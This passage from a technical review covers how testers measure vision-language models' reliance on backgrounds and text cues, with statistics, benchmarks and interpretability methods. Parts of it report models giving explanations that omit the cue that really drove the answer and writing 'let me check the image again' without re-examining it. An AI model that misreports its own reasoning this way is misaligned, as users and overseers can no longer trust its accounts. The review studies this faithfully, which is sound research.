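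Editing a picture can itself lower a model's accuracy, so a test for reliance on background could compare two edited versions of each picture. Suppose a model detects 98% of cows in original pasture photographs, 80% after an editor replaces the pasture with a beach, and 94% after the editor puts a pasture back. Detection drops 18 points from the original photographs to the beach versions, but 4 of those points come from editing, which leaves a background effect of 14 points.

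The method depends on two assumptions, which Reber and colleagues state for text. The first is that an edit's side effects do not depend on its direction. This may be roughly true of swapping a pasture and a beach, but erasing a cow and painting one in are different tasks with different errors. The second is that the side effects change the score by the same amount whether or not the attribute is present. Images add a further difficulty because artefacts may build up with each edit, whereas a typo in a text is corrected only once.

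### Confidence intervals

If all the pictures are different, the standard error of a difference between two rates is:

SE = √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ]

The context reliance of 25 points comes from p₁ = 0.30 and p₂ = 0.05, with 100 pictures in each sample, so its standard error is 5.1 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 10 points, each way, so it runs from 15 to 35 points.

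For the four kinds of cow picture, the same method gives an uncertainty of ±6 points for the average object and background effects and ±13 for the interaction. The background effect of 22 points is therefore well established, but the interaction of −8 could easily be due to chance.

Those 25 points come from two questions about the same pictures, so treating the samples as independent is not quite right. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the difference for each item first and then the standard error of those differences. If r is the correlation between the two sets of scores:

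SE(paired)² = SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × r × SE₁ × SE₂

Pairing helps most when the same pictures are hard under both conditions. Suppose a model detects 60 of 100 partly hidden cows in pastures and 50 of the same cows after an edit moves them to a beach. If we treat the two sets of answers as independent, the difference is 10 ± 14 points and could be zero. But if 12 cows went from detected to missed, 2 went from missed to detected and the other 86 answers stayed the same, the paired interval is 10 ± 7 points, which excludes zero. Pairing would probably help little with the cow and umbrella questions because the two answers are only weakly related.

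McNemar's test is the usual significance test for paired yes/no answers, and it uses only the pairs that changed. If b changed one way and c the other:

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

Here z is (12 − 2)/√14, or 2.67, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.008. This formula is only an approximation when there are few changed pairs. The traditional alternative is an exact test, which calculates the probability that 14 fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 12 to 2. That probability is 0.013.

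Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, found the exact test too cautious. Across 9,595 scenarios with no real difference, its false alarm rate averaged only 2%, below the 5% limit. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact test's p-value and gives 0.007 here. Its false alarm rate never exceeded 5% in their scenarios, and it detects real differences more often than the exact test.

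McNemar's test measures only the net change. If moving the cows to a beach made the model miss 15 cows it had detected and detect 15 it had missed, z would be zero even though 30% of the answers had changed. The tester should report both counts and compare their sum with the number of answers that a placebo edit changes.

### Several edits of one photograph

Five edited versions of each of 20 photographs provide less evidence than 100 different photographs. If all five versions always gave the same result, the sample would contain only 20 independent cases, and the correct confidence interval would be about 2.2 (√5) times as wide as the one from the usual formula. In one reading test where many questions share a passage, Miller found that the standard error was three times as large after he accounted for the shared passages.

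One remedy is to estimate uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole photographs, keeping each one together with all its edits. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) similarly resamples questions together with their paraphrases. The Python library *evalci* (2026) handles both paired answers and related items.

Some of the uncertainty comes from randomness in the model's answers. Using the model's probability of "yes" instead of a single sampled answer removes that part. In an example where the questions are evenly spread from very easy to very hard, Miller calculates that this cuts the variance by two thirds. He advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls the randomness, because this changes the behaviour the tester wants to measure.

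With 100 photographs, Mohammad and Younis's context reliance scores had a typical standard error of 3.3 points and a standard deviation of 7.3 points across models. That is precise enough to distinguish models with high and low reliance, but not to rank similar models. Text reliance varied much more, with a standard deviation of 21 points across models, so 100 photographs were enough to rank most of them.

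### Confirming the result on unedited pictures

A test on edited pictures is useful only if it predicts errors on unedited ones. Mohammad and Younis compared each model's reliance on background context with its failures on three sets of unedited pictures. The table also shows how well the models' general tendency to answer "yes" predicted the same failures. A rank correlation of 1 means that the score ranked the models in the same order as their failures did.

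| Unedited pictures | Models | Correlation with reliance | Correlation with tendency to say "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO photographs, asking about absent objects that the scene suggests | 18 | .78 | .53 |
| DASH-B, web images chosen because they caused false reports | 9 | .80 | .98 |
| SCAM, objects with a misleading word on a sticker | 9 | .93 | .55 |

The researchers did not use the nine models in the last two rows to design the score. The sticker result is the strongest, and it stayed at .90 after the researchers adjusted for the models' tendency to say "yes". Its 95% confidence interval runs from .58 to 1.00. Six of the nine models share the same architecture, so they provide less independent evidence than nine unrelated models would. On DASH-B, the correlation for the nine models disappeared (−.03) after the same adjustment, so context reliance provided no information there beyond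 the tendency to say "yes".

Measuring a model's reliance on one cue reveals little about its reliance on another. Among 18 models, the correlation between text reliance and context reliance was −.34, with an interval from −.76 to .20. Results differed even between two kinds of misleading text. Reliance on sentences that deny an object had a correlation of −.50 with failures on text stickers, so using the first to rank models on the second would have put them in roughly the wrong order.

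Testing with a single text design can underestimate how much a model relies on the text. For six models, a new sentence design changed the answer 1.6 to 2.3 times as often as a single earlier design had predicted. Reliance measured with yes/no questions also did not predict which models the text would mislead when they had to name the object (−.02). A tester should therefore use several versions of each cue and the type of question people will ask in practice.

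Unedited photographs can have wrong labels, so some correct answers are counted as errors. To look for wrong labels, Mohammad and Younis had Claude Opus 5.5 check the questions on which at least 27 of 30 models disagreed with the label. They estimate that about a tenth of their misleading questions from OpenImages, a large public set of photographs, have wrong labels. Removing the flagged questions cut one model's error rate on the misleading OpenImages questions from 18.4% to 9.1%.

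### Predicting errors on a new set of pictures

How much a model's reliance matters depends on how often the cue misleads. Mohammad and Younis predict a model's error on a new set of pictures by adding up:

predicted error = source error + sum over cues of (reliance × share of questions on which the cue misleads)

The source error is the model's error rate on labelled questions where no cue misleads. Suppose model A has a source error of 4% and a context reliance of 25 points, and model B has 10% and 10 points. If the background misleads on 10% of questions, the predicted errors are 6.5% for A and 11% for B. If it misleads on 80%, they are 24% and 18%, so B is the better choice. The predicted errors are equal when the background misleads on 40% of questions.

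The share of misleading questions in a new set is usually unknown. Mohammad and Younis estimate it with a separate detector and correct for the detector's known mistakes:

estimated share = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

With the correction, even a poor detector can be used, but the estimate is imprecise. On COCO, their detector flagged 37.7% of the misleading questions and 21.3% of the others. With 200 questions, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 20 percentage points. For six test sets in which 80% of the questions were misleading, the estimates ranged from 59% to 100%.

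In a preregistered test, the researchers chose a model for each test set before any of the 21 candidates answered the questions. The background was misleading in 80% of the questions. On new pictures from OpenImages and Objects365, another large set of photographs, the model with the lowest source error got 30.4% of questions wrong, compared with 18.8% for the model with the lowest predicted error. The researchers had predicted an improvement on COCO, but the two were effectively tied there, at 6.6% and 6.4%.

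For all eight test sets in the successful result, InternVL3-14B had the lowest source error and Qwen2.5-VL-7B had the lowest predicted error, so the result shows that the method made one good choice that held up on new pictures. A simpler rule, choosing the model that falsely reported the fewest absent objects on an existing benchmark, would also have picked Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Over a wider range of test sets, the simpler rule's choice was on average 4.4 points behind the best model, compared with 2.2 for the full method.

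The failure on COCO seems to come from easy questions. All 21 models correctly answered about 70% of the COCO questions that counted as misleading, compared with 31% on OpenImages. The predicted error on the new COCO pictures averaged 35%, but the actual error averaged under 8%. A picture can include the object's partners without misleading a model, so these predictions are better for ranking models than for estimating their error rates.

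### Controlling the share of misleading questions

A model's accuracy on a benchmark also depends on what share of the pictures contain a misleading cue. Mohammad and Younis built CueDial to vary this share while keeping everything else the same. In each test set, half the questions share the same correct answer and have no misleading cue. The other half have the opposite answer, and the researchers choose how many of these include a misleading cue. The share of questions with a misleading cue can therefore range from zero to half of the set, while half the correct answers are always "yes".

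For example, suppose we test the cow model from the start of this section on a set of pictures. Half show a cow in a pasture, and the model is wrong on 2% of these. The rest show either an empty beach, where it is wrong 4% of the time, or an empty pasture, where it is wrong 30% of the time.

| Cow in pasture | Empty beach | Empty pasture | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 3% |
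| 50% | 25% | 25% | 9.5% |
| 50% | 0% | 50% | 16% |

The same model would be 97% accurate on one version of the test and 84% accurate on another. Each added percentage point in the share of empty pastures raises the error rate by 0.26 points, the difference between 30% and 4%.

CueDial contains 32,621 questions about scene context and text in images, with answers from 40 models. It can be used to compare ways of choosing a model without labelled test pictures. Choosing the most confident model is common but risky, because misled models often remain confident. When text in the picture denied a visible object, average confidence fell only from .94 to .86, and choosing by confidence could select a model whose error was more than 40 points above the best model's. The method based on reliance stayed within 3 points of the best.

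Using reliance to choose a model worked less well when the scene was the misleading cue, even though the researchers supplied the true share of misleading questions. Methods that ran every candidate model on the test pictures did better on three of the four image collections. On the fourth, COCO, choosing the model with the lowest source error worked better than using reliance.

### When effects do not add up

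The prediction formula assumes that the effects of different cues add up, but they often don't. Mohammad and Younis tested this on Waterbirds by combining misleading backgrounds, text and hints in the prompt. They compared the resulting loss of accuracy with the sum of the losses from each cue alone. The two differed by 14 points on average. The combined loss was more than 10 points smaller than the sum in 36% of cases, and more than 10 points larger in 8%.

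A combined loss smaller than the sum of the separate losses is unsurprising. If misleading text alone lowers a model's accuracy from 90% to 30%, and so does a misleading hint, the two together cannot lower it by 120 points. A combined loss larger than the sum is more worrying, because a tester who measured each cue separately would underestimate the error. Overdetermination can also hide a model's reliance on a cue. If a pasture and a fence are each enough to make a model report a cow, removing only one will not change the answer.

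To detect these cases, the tester has to test every combination of the cues, both with and without the object. A cow, a pasture and a fence can each be present or absent, which gives eight combinations, or 800 pictures at 100 per combination. Testing only combinations of cues that had an effect on their own would take fewer pictures, but it would miss the combined effect of the pasture and the fence.

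## Whether explanations and internal activity reveal the cue

Testing every combination of cues can take hundreds of pictures, and asking the model why it gave its answer would be easier. Most vision-language models will explain an answer on request, and reasoning models write out their steps before answering.

An explanation is faithful if it names what caused the answer, and plausible if it sounds convincing. Suppose a model answers "cow" for a photograph of a distant cow because of the pasture, then explains that it recognised the animal's body and legs. The explanation is plausible and describes the photograph correctly, but it is unfaithful. A detailed explanation isn't necessarily faithful either, since models in *Mirage* wrote detailed descriptions of images they had never received.

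### Editing out what an explanation cites

Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025), in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, treat an explanation as a claim that a tester can check. If a model cites a yellow traffic light as the reason for its answer, turning the light green should change the answer. Their method has four automatic steps:

1. The model answers a question about a picture, then explains the answer by citing the most important visual features.
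2. A language model picks out those features and writes an instruction for changing each one.
3. An image editor carries out the instruction.
4. The model answers and explains again, and a language model judges whether the new answer fits the edit and whether the new explanation reflects it.

A cited feature passes only if both judgements are positive. Ding and colleagues tested five models on 120 questions from OK-VQA, whose questions about pictures also require general knowledge.

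| Model | New answer fits the edit | New explanation reflects the edit | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 0.599 | 0.503 | 0.435 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.605 | 0.622 | 0.504 |
| InternVL3-14B | 0.604 | 0.652 | 0.556 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.658 | 0.626 | 0.559 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.712 | 0.743 | 0.674 |

Even for the best model, about a third of the cited features failed. But the score depends heavily on the language model that chooses the edits and judges the results. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.674 with Gemini 2.5 Pro in that role and 0.555 with Qwen3-235B. The lower score would put it level with InternVL3 and Qwen2.5-VL in the table. Ding and colleagues report this comparison only for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so it is unclear whether the ranking would stay the same with a different language model in that role. Changing the image editor moved the score by no more than 0.03.

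Some failures may come from faulty image edits. The judge receives the editing instruction and the model's replies but not the images, so a model that correctly keeps its answer after a faulty edit can still fail the test. The automatic checks on edits in *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs* would catch some of these cases. One sample instruction also breaks the method's rule of changing one thing at a time, because it turns a male firefighter into a woman and replaces the hose with a cello.

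Overdetermination also makes it hard to test an explanation by removing the feature it cites. If a model cites a cow's horns and the editor removes them, the rest of the cow is still visible and "cow" is still correct. A judge who expects a new answer will fail the model, and one who accepts the old answer learns nothing about whether the horns mattered. Even when a model passes, its explanation may omit a cue. A model that needs both a cow and a pasture could cite the cow alone and pass, because removing the cow would change its answer.

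### Cues that explanations leave out

A tester can look for omitted cues by using a cue known to change the answer and checking whether the model mentions it. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, did this with 100 questions about which of two boxed objects is closer to the camera. They added cues to the text (a hint, asterisks around one option, or a change in the order of the options) or to the image (a written hint, a thicker box, or a change in which object was on the left). Each question had two versions, one with the cue favouring the right answer and one with it favouring the wrong answer. When a model got the first right and the second wrong, they used GPT-4.1 to judge whether the model's reasoning stated that it had relied on the cue.

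Models trained with reinforcement learning to reason, such as o4-mini and Gemini 2.5, mentioned the cue that influenced their answer far more often than the other models, whose rate was close to zero. Even these models mentioned image cues less often than text cues, and they almost never mentioned the thickness of a box or an object's position. The true rates may be somewhat higher for the closed models, because OpenAI provides only a summary of o4-mini's reasoning and Gemini had to repeat its reasoning in its answer.

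Sometimes the reasoning supported the right answer and then switched to a different one without explanation. One model wrote that a refrigerator looked smaller and more distant than a door, but concluded that the refrigerator was closer. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest using such contradictions as a warning sign when a model doesn't mention the cue, but contradictions were also less common with image cues.

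They then looked at correlations that models had picked up in training. On Waterbirds, explanations from 12 models cited the background as a reason in 41% to 94% of the cases examined. LLaVA-CoT had the highest rate. It was right on 95% of birds with matching backgrounds and 36% of the others. The second test was hair colour in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which blond hair is more common among women. Explanations from eleven models never cited gender as a reason, and those from the twelfth did so 1% of the time.

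Balasubramanian and colleagues suspect that models mention a cue when using it seems reasonable, but they say they have no theory to explain the difference. The CelebA result is less certain than the others. It compares photographs of different people, and the gaps in accuracy were mostly small (93% against 86% for o4-mini, for example). Blond men's hair may be harder to classify. If so, gender did not cause the errors, and an explanation that left gender out would be faithful.

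### Claims to have checked the image again

Reasoning models often write sentences such as "Wait, let me check the image again." Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, tested whether the models then re-examine the image. They let a model reason about one picture, added such a sentence, and replaced the picture with a similar one that had a different correct answer. The model then continued from its earlier reasoning. They tested 15 open models on 800 pairs of pictures they made from questions in mathematics and other academic subjects.

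| Qwen3-VL model | Accuracy without a swap | After a swap, with the model's own "check" | After a swap, when the user asks for a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B Instruct | 69.1% | 46.6% | 58.2% |
| 8B Thinking | 76.0% | 36.6% | 67.5% |
| 235B Instruct | 81.1% | 61.3% | 77.9% |
| 235B Thinking | 88.8% | 34.1% | 85.4% |

The paper defines the first column as accuracy on the second picture, but elsewhere it lists the same 88.8% for the first picture and 84.4% for the second. The drop is about 50 points either way. The Thinking models did about as badly when Shi and colleagues swapped the picture at a point where the models had written such a remark themselves, so the artificial sentence does not cause the drop.

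The Thinking models, which write longer reasoning, lost more accuracy than the Instruct models. The length of the text seems to matter, since accuracy fell steadily as Shi and colleagues kept more of the 235B Thinking model's earlier reasoning. Yet the same model recovered almost completely when the user asked it to look again, with all the earlier reasoning still there, so it could evidently read the new picture. The user's request may also have hinted that the first answer was wrong.

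In ordinary use the picture does not change halfway through, so relying on earlier notes does harm only when the first reading was wrong and a second look would help. The experiment shows that a model's written claim to have checked the image is poor evidence that it did. Answers that still fitted the first picture suggest that the model did use the image when it first answered.

### Explaining causes and effects in a scene

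An explanation may also contain "causal reasoning" in the second sense, meaning that it describes causes in the scene, such as rain making someone open an umbrella.

Weng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *What's Missing in Vision-Language Models?*, tested whether models can identify which of two events caused the other. Their VQA-Causal set has 1,947 pictures with pairs of captions that differ only in the direction of cause and effect. For example, one caption says that the rain caused the woman to hold an umbrella, and the other says that her holding it caused the rain. Nine models that score how well a caption matches a picture chose the right caption 48.5% to 51.6% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and people scored about 99%. The same models ranked two true captions above two false ones for 72% to 96% of pictures in a test of objects and activities, compared with 17% for guessing.

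A model can score near 50% overall and still strongly prefer one kind of caption. Each picture came with 12 pairs of captions that used different causal phrases. NegCLIP, a version of CLIP trained to notice word order, chose the correct caption 60% to 70% of the time when the phrase put the effect first, as in "is caused by", but 26% to 39% of the time when it put the cause first, as in "lead to". A preference for captions that begin with the effect would produce this pattern.

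The test may have little to do with vision. A reader could often choose the right caption without the picture, by knowing, for example, that holding an umbrella never causes rain. Weng and colleagues tested this with Vicuna, a text-only model from 2023, which scored 50.9%. They conclude that text alone is not enough, but a better language model might well succeed.

Models may seldom see causal language in training, since only 0.08% of a sample of 5.2 million LAION-400M captions contained an explicit causal expression. Further training on caption pairs with reversed causes raised NegCLIP's score from 50.9% to 61.5%, and from 51.3% to 57.4% on a second set of pictures that the training had not covered.

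CAGE, a benchmark by Hoang and Hasan (2026), in *The Abstraction Gap in Vision-Language Causal Reasoning*, compares fluent text with explicit causal chains. Asked what a strong wind would do to the umbrellas on a beach, a model might write "strong wind → force on umbrellas → umbrellas topple". The full set has 49,500 questions about 5,500 photographs, of which the main test uses 500. The questions cover what is visible, what an action would do, and how things would have differed in other circumstances. Two language models score the answers from 0 to 10. The abstraction gap is:

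gap = (text score − chain score) / text score

The text score comes from a separate run in which the model writes only ordinary text. The scores below are for questions about other circumstances, while the gap also covers questions about actions.

| Model | Text score | Chain score | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 7.94 | 7.61 | 0.03 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 7.99 | 4.28 | 0.50 |
| InternVL2 | 7.12 | 2.51 | 0.57 |
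| LLaVA-CoT | 4.68 | 1.60 | 0.67 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 6.68 | 2.05 | 0.70 |
| LLaVA-RLHF | 6.92 | 1.32 | 0.84 |
| CogVLM2 | 8.11 | 1.37 | 0.88 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 7.06 | 0.75 | 0.92 |

Seven of the eight models had a gap of at least 0.50, while LLaVA-NeXT had almost none. According to the abstract, the seven models' chain scores were below 2.5, but Qwen-VL-Chat and InternVL2 scored higher. Among newer models, Gemini 2.5 Flash had no gap and Qwen3-VL had a gap of 0.31, so the problem is not inherent in models of this type.

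Many of the low scores come from missing chains. CogVLM2 wrote ordinary text with no chain in 81% of cases, and LLaVA-RLHF returned nothing in 76%. Hoang and Hasan also tried comma-separated lists, which made two of four models worse, but a model that struggles with one unusual format may struggle with another. The order of the request also mattered, as Qwen-VL-Chat's gap fell from 0.50 to 0.14 when the text came before the chain. Hoang and Hasan acknowledge that they cannot fully separate poor reasoning from trouble with the format.

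Training on 45,000 examples helped Qwen-VL-Chat but lowered MiniGPT-4's chain score from 2.05 to 0.54. MiniGPT-4 did equally badly whether or not the training examples included chains. This is odd because models usually learn an output format easily, so a problem with the training is hard to rule out.

Hoang and Hasan describe the chain test as a measure of faithfulness, but a model could write a perfect chain that had no influence on its answer. So even Gemini's result does not show that its explanations are faithful in the sense used here.

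Pratama, Han and Ding (2026), in *Diagnosing Causal Reasoning in Vision-Language Models via Structured Relevance Graphs*, score models separately on finding the relevant evidence, connecting it to a conclusion, and answering correctly. For the question "Have these people just married?", the evidence includes a wedding dress and a decorated cake. On their benchmark, ViLCaR, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 76.3% of questions correctly but scored only 0.458 for identifying the evidence. Adding graphs of causally relevant objects, attributes and assumptions to the prompt raised the evidence score to 0.488 and the reasoning score from 0.652 to 0.690, while accuracy rose only slightly, to 76.8%.

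Pratama and colleagues conclude that models can already reason and fail mainly because they lack structure to guide them. Their results offer only modest support for this. They tested one model and report the best of their set-ups with graphs, yet the evidence score was still below one half. The score also depends on whether the model's wording resembles a reference graph, so a model can lose points for not mentioning evidence that it used.

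### Changing the model's internal state

A tester can examine a model's internal state instead of relying on what it writes. Differences in that state don't necessarily affect the answer, as Bhat and Yamasaki's comparison of camera views illustrated. Activation patching tests directly whether they do. The tester runs the model on two inputs that lead to different answers and saves its internal state. The tester then runs one input again, replaces part of the internal state with the matching part from the other run, and measures how much the answer changes.

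Sadanandan and Behzadan used a form of patching to study why rewording a question changed MedGemma-4B's answers about chest X-rays. They collected 158 clear cases and analysed them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks an internal vector down into many features, few of which are active at once (here, about 77 of 16,384). Feature 3818, halfway through the model, often changed sharply when the wording did.

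The feature responded to formal language. Its value was 342 for "Is there radiographic evidence of X?" and 68 for "Any evidence of X here?", so it was not just detecting the word "evidence". When it was active, the model was more likely to answer "no".

For each case, Sadanandan and Behzadan removed the change in this feature from the run with the reworded question. They measured the effect on the margin, which is the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no". The share of the change that patching undoes is:

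recovery = (patched margin − reworded margin) / (original margin − reworded margin)

Suppose the original question gives a margin of 2 and the reworded one gives −1. If patching raises the margin to 0.35, it recovers 45% of the drop and the answer is "yes" again. If the margins were instead 1 and −2, the same recovery would raise the margin only to −0.65, and the answer would still be "no". In the experiment, average recovery was 44.8%, and the original answer returned in 23 of the 158 cases (15%).

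The researchers also used these cases to help choose the feature, so the results could exaggerate its effect. A wider test partly avoids this problem. Setting the feature to zero for all 4,407 questions from the Boston hospital cut the flip rate from 15.6% to 10.8%, a relative fall of 31%, and lowered accuracy by 1.3 points. Suppressing random features had no effect. On questions from the Valencia hospital, setting the feature to zero cut flips by a fifth.

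Feature 3818 is therefore one cause of the flips, but other features contribute too. Suppressing any one of the five features that changed most cut flips by 18% to 31%. Those reductions add up to more than 100%, so the features' effects must overlap, and we can't assign each feature a fixed share of the flips. Even a complete account of the flips would explain only the effect of the wording, not whether a stable answer came from the lung or from something else in the X-ray. Sadanandan and Behzadan examined just one layer of one model, and other models may handle formal language differently.

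### Pictures that contradict general knowledge

In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) examined the internal activity of three models, each with about 7 billion parameters, as the models answered questions about pictures that contradict general knowledge, such as a blue strawberry. The researchers asked either "What color is this strawberry?" or "What color are most strawberries?" The models answered the first question correctly for 82–84% of the recoloured objects. On the second, accuracy fell from 84–87% with normal pictures to 38–47% with recoloured ones, because the models often gave the colour in the picture.

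To see how an answer developed, the researchers converted the internal state at each layer into word probabilities, which the model normally does only at the end. When they asked what color most strawberries are and showed a blue one, "red" tended to gain probability in the middle and later layers before "blue" overtook it. Some answers switched back and forth across layers. You therefore can't tell from the final answer that two cues were competing.

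They then steered the models to change their answers. For the same unusual pictures, they calculated the average difference between the internal states produced by the "this" question and the "most" question. Adding this difference to a model's internal state pushed its answers towards the picture, and subtracting it pushed them towards general knowledge. Among answers that had been wrong, adding it produced the answer shown in the picture for 92.5% of colour questions and 74.6% of size questions. Subtracting it worked less well, at about 53% for colour and 42% for size.

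Steering shows that these internal states affect the answer, but it is less clear what they represent. The difference comes from two questions about the same picture, so adding it may make the model treat a question about most strawberries as a question about the one in the picture. That would change the answer without showing what makes the model answer from the picture or from its general knowledge when the question is clear.

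### Attention maps and attribution scores

Attention maps are a popular way to show which parts of an image a model attends to. A model's attention weights determine how much information each token takes from the others. A map of the weights on image tokens therefore shows where the information came from, but not whether it affected the answer.

When MedGemma-4B's answers flipped, 8.4% of its attention to the X-ray fell within the box that radiologists had drawn around the finding, compared with 14.2% when its answers were stable. Failure to attend to the finding might have caused the flips, but small findings could also produce this result, since a small box contains less attention and a small finding is harder to see. Sadanandan and Behzadan call this attention measure an imperfect proxy.

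Shi and colleagues use attention to explain why a user's request worked better than the model's own remark about checking. In one layer of the 235B Thinking model, attention to the image rose by 2.21 after the user's request and by 1.07 after the model's remark. But it started lower before the user's request, and the levels afterwards were much closer, at 2.85 and 2.41. In another layer, the levels afterwards were almost identical (1.21 and 1.20), although accuracy differed by 51 points.

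An intervention that doubled the attention weights on image tokens gave stronger evidence. It raised the 8B Thinking model's post-swap accuracy from 36.6% to 54.8%, so too little attention to the image was part of the problem for that model. Its accuracy was still well below the 67.5% it reached when the user asked.

Attribution scores estimate how much each part of the input contributed to an answer. Many of these scores use Shapley values, a method from game theory that adds the parts in every possible order and averages the change each one makes. For example, the small cow model that uses only the larger of its two cues is given a close cow in a pasture. Adding the cow first raises the score from −1.5 to 0.5, a gain of 2, and adding it after the pasture gains nothing. The average is 1, and the pasture also gets 1. Shapley values give credit to both cues even though removing either one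 alone wouldn't change the score. In the model that adds its cues, each gets 2. Both models divide the credit equally, so the shares alone don't distinguish them.

Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, applied two such measures to four models with 7 billion parameters each. MM-SHAP adds up the absolute Shapley values of the image tokens and those of the text tokens, and reports each total as a share of the whole:

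image share = image total / (image total + text total)

The text contributed more than the image in every task. The image contributed more when the models wrote explanations than when they gave answers. A large text share does not prove that a model ignored the picture, because the text includes the question. Changing "cow" to "horse" in the question should change the answer even if the model reads every picture correctly. The image share also counts the cow and the pasture together, so it could be high for a model that relied entirely on backgrounds.

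CC-SHAP compares how much each input token contributes to a model's answer with how much it contributes to the model's explanation. The score ranges from −1 for opposite patterns of contribution to 1 for identical ones. Parcalabescu and Frank rightly call this self-consistency rather than faithfulness. If the pasture in an image leads a model both to answer "cow" and to write "because it has horns", the two patterns can match closely even though the explanation names the wrong cue.

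Patching, steering and attention measurements also require access to a model's internal state. Outside testers don't have that access for closed models such as GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4, so they have to rely on edited pictures and the models' answers to them.
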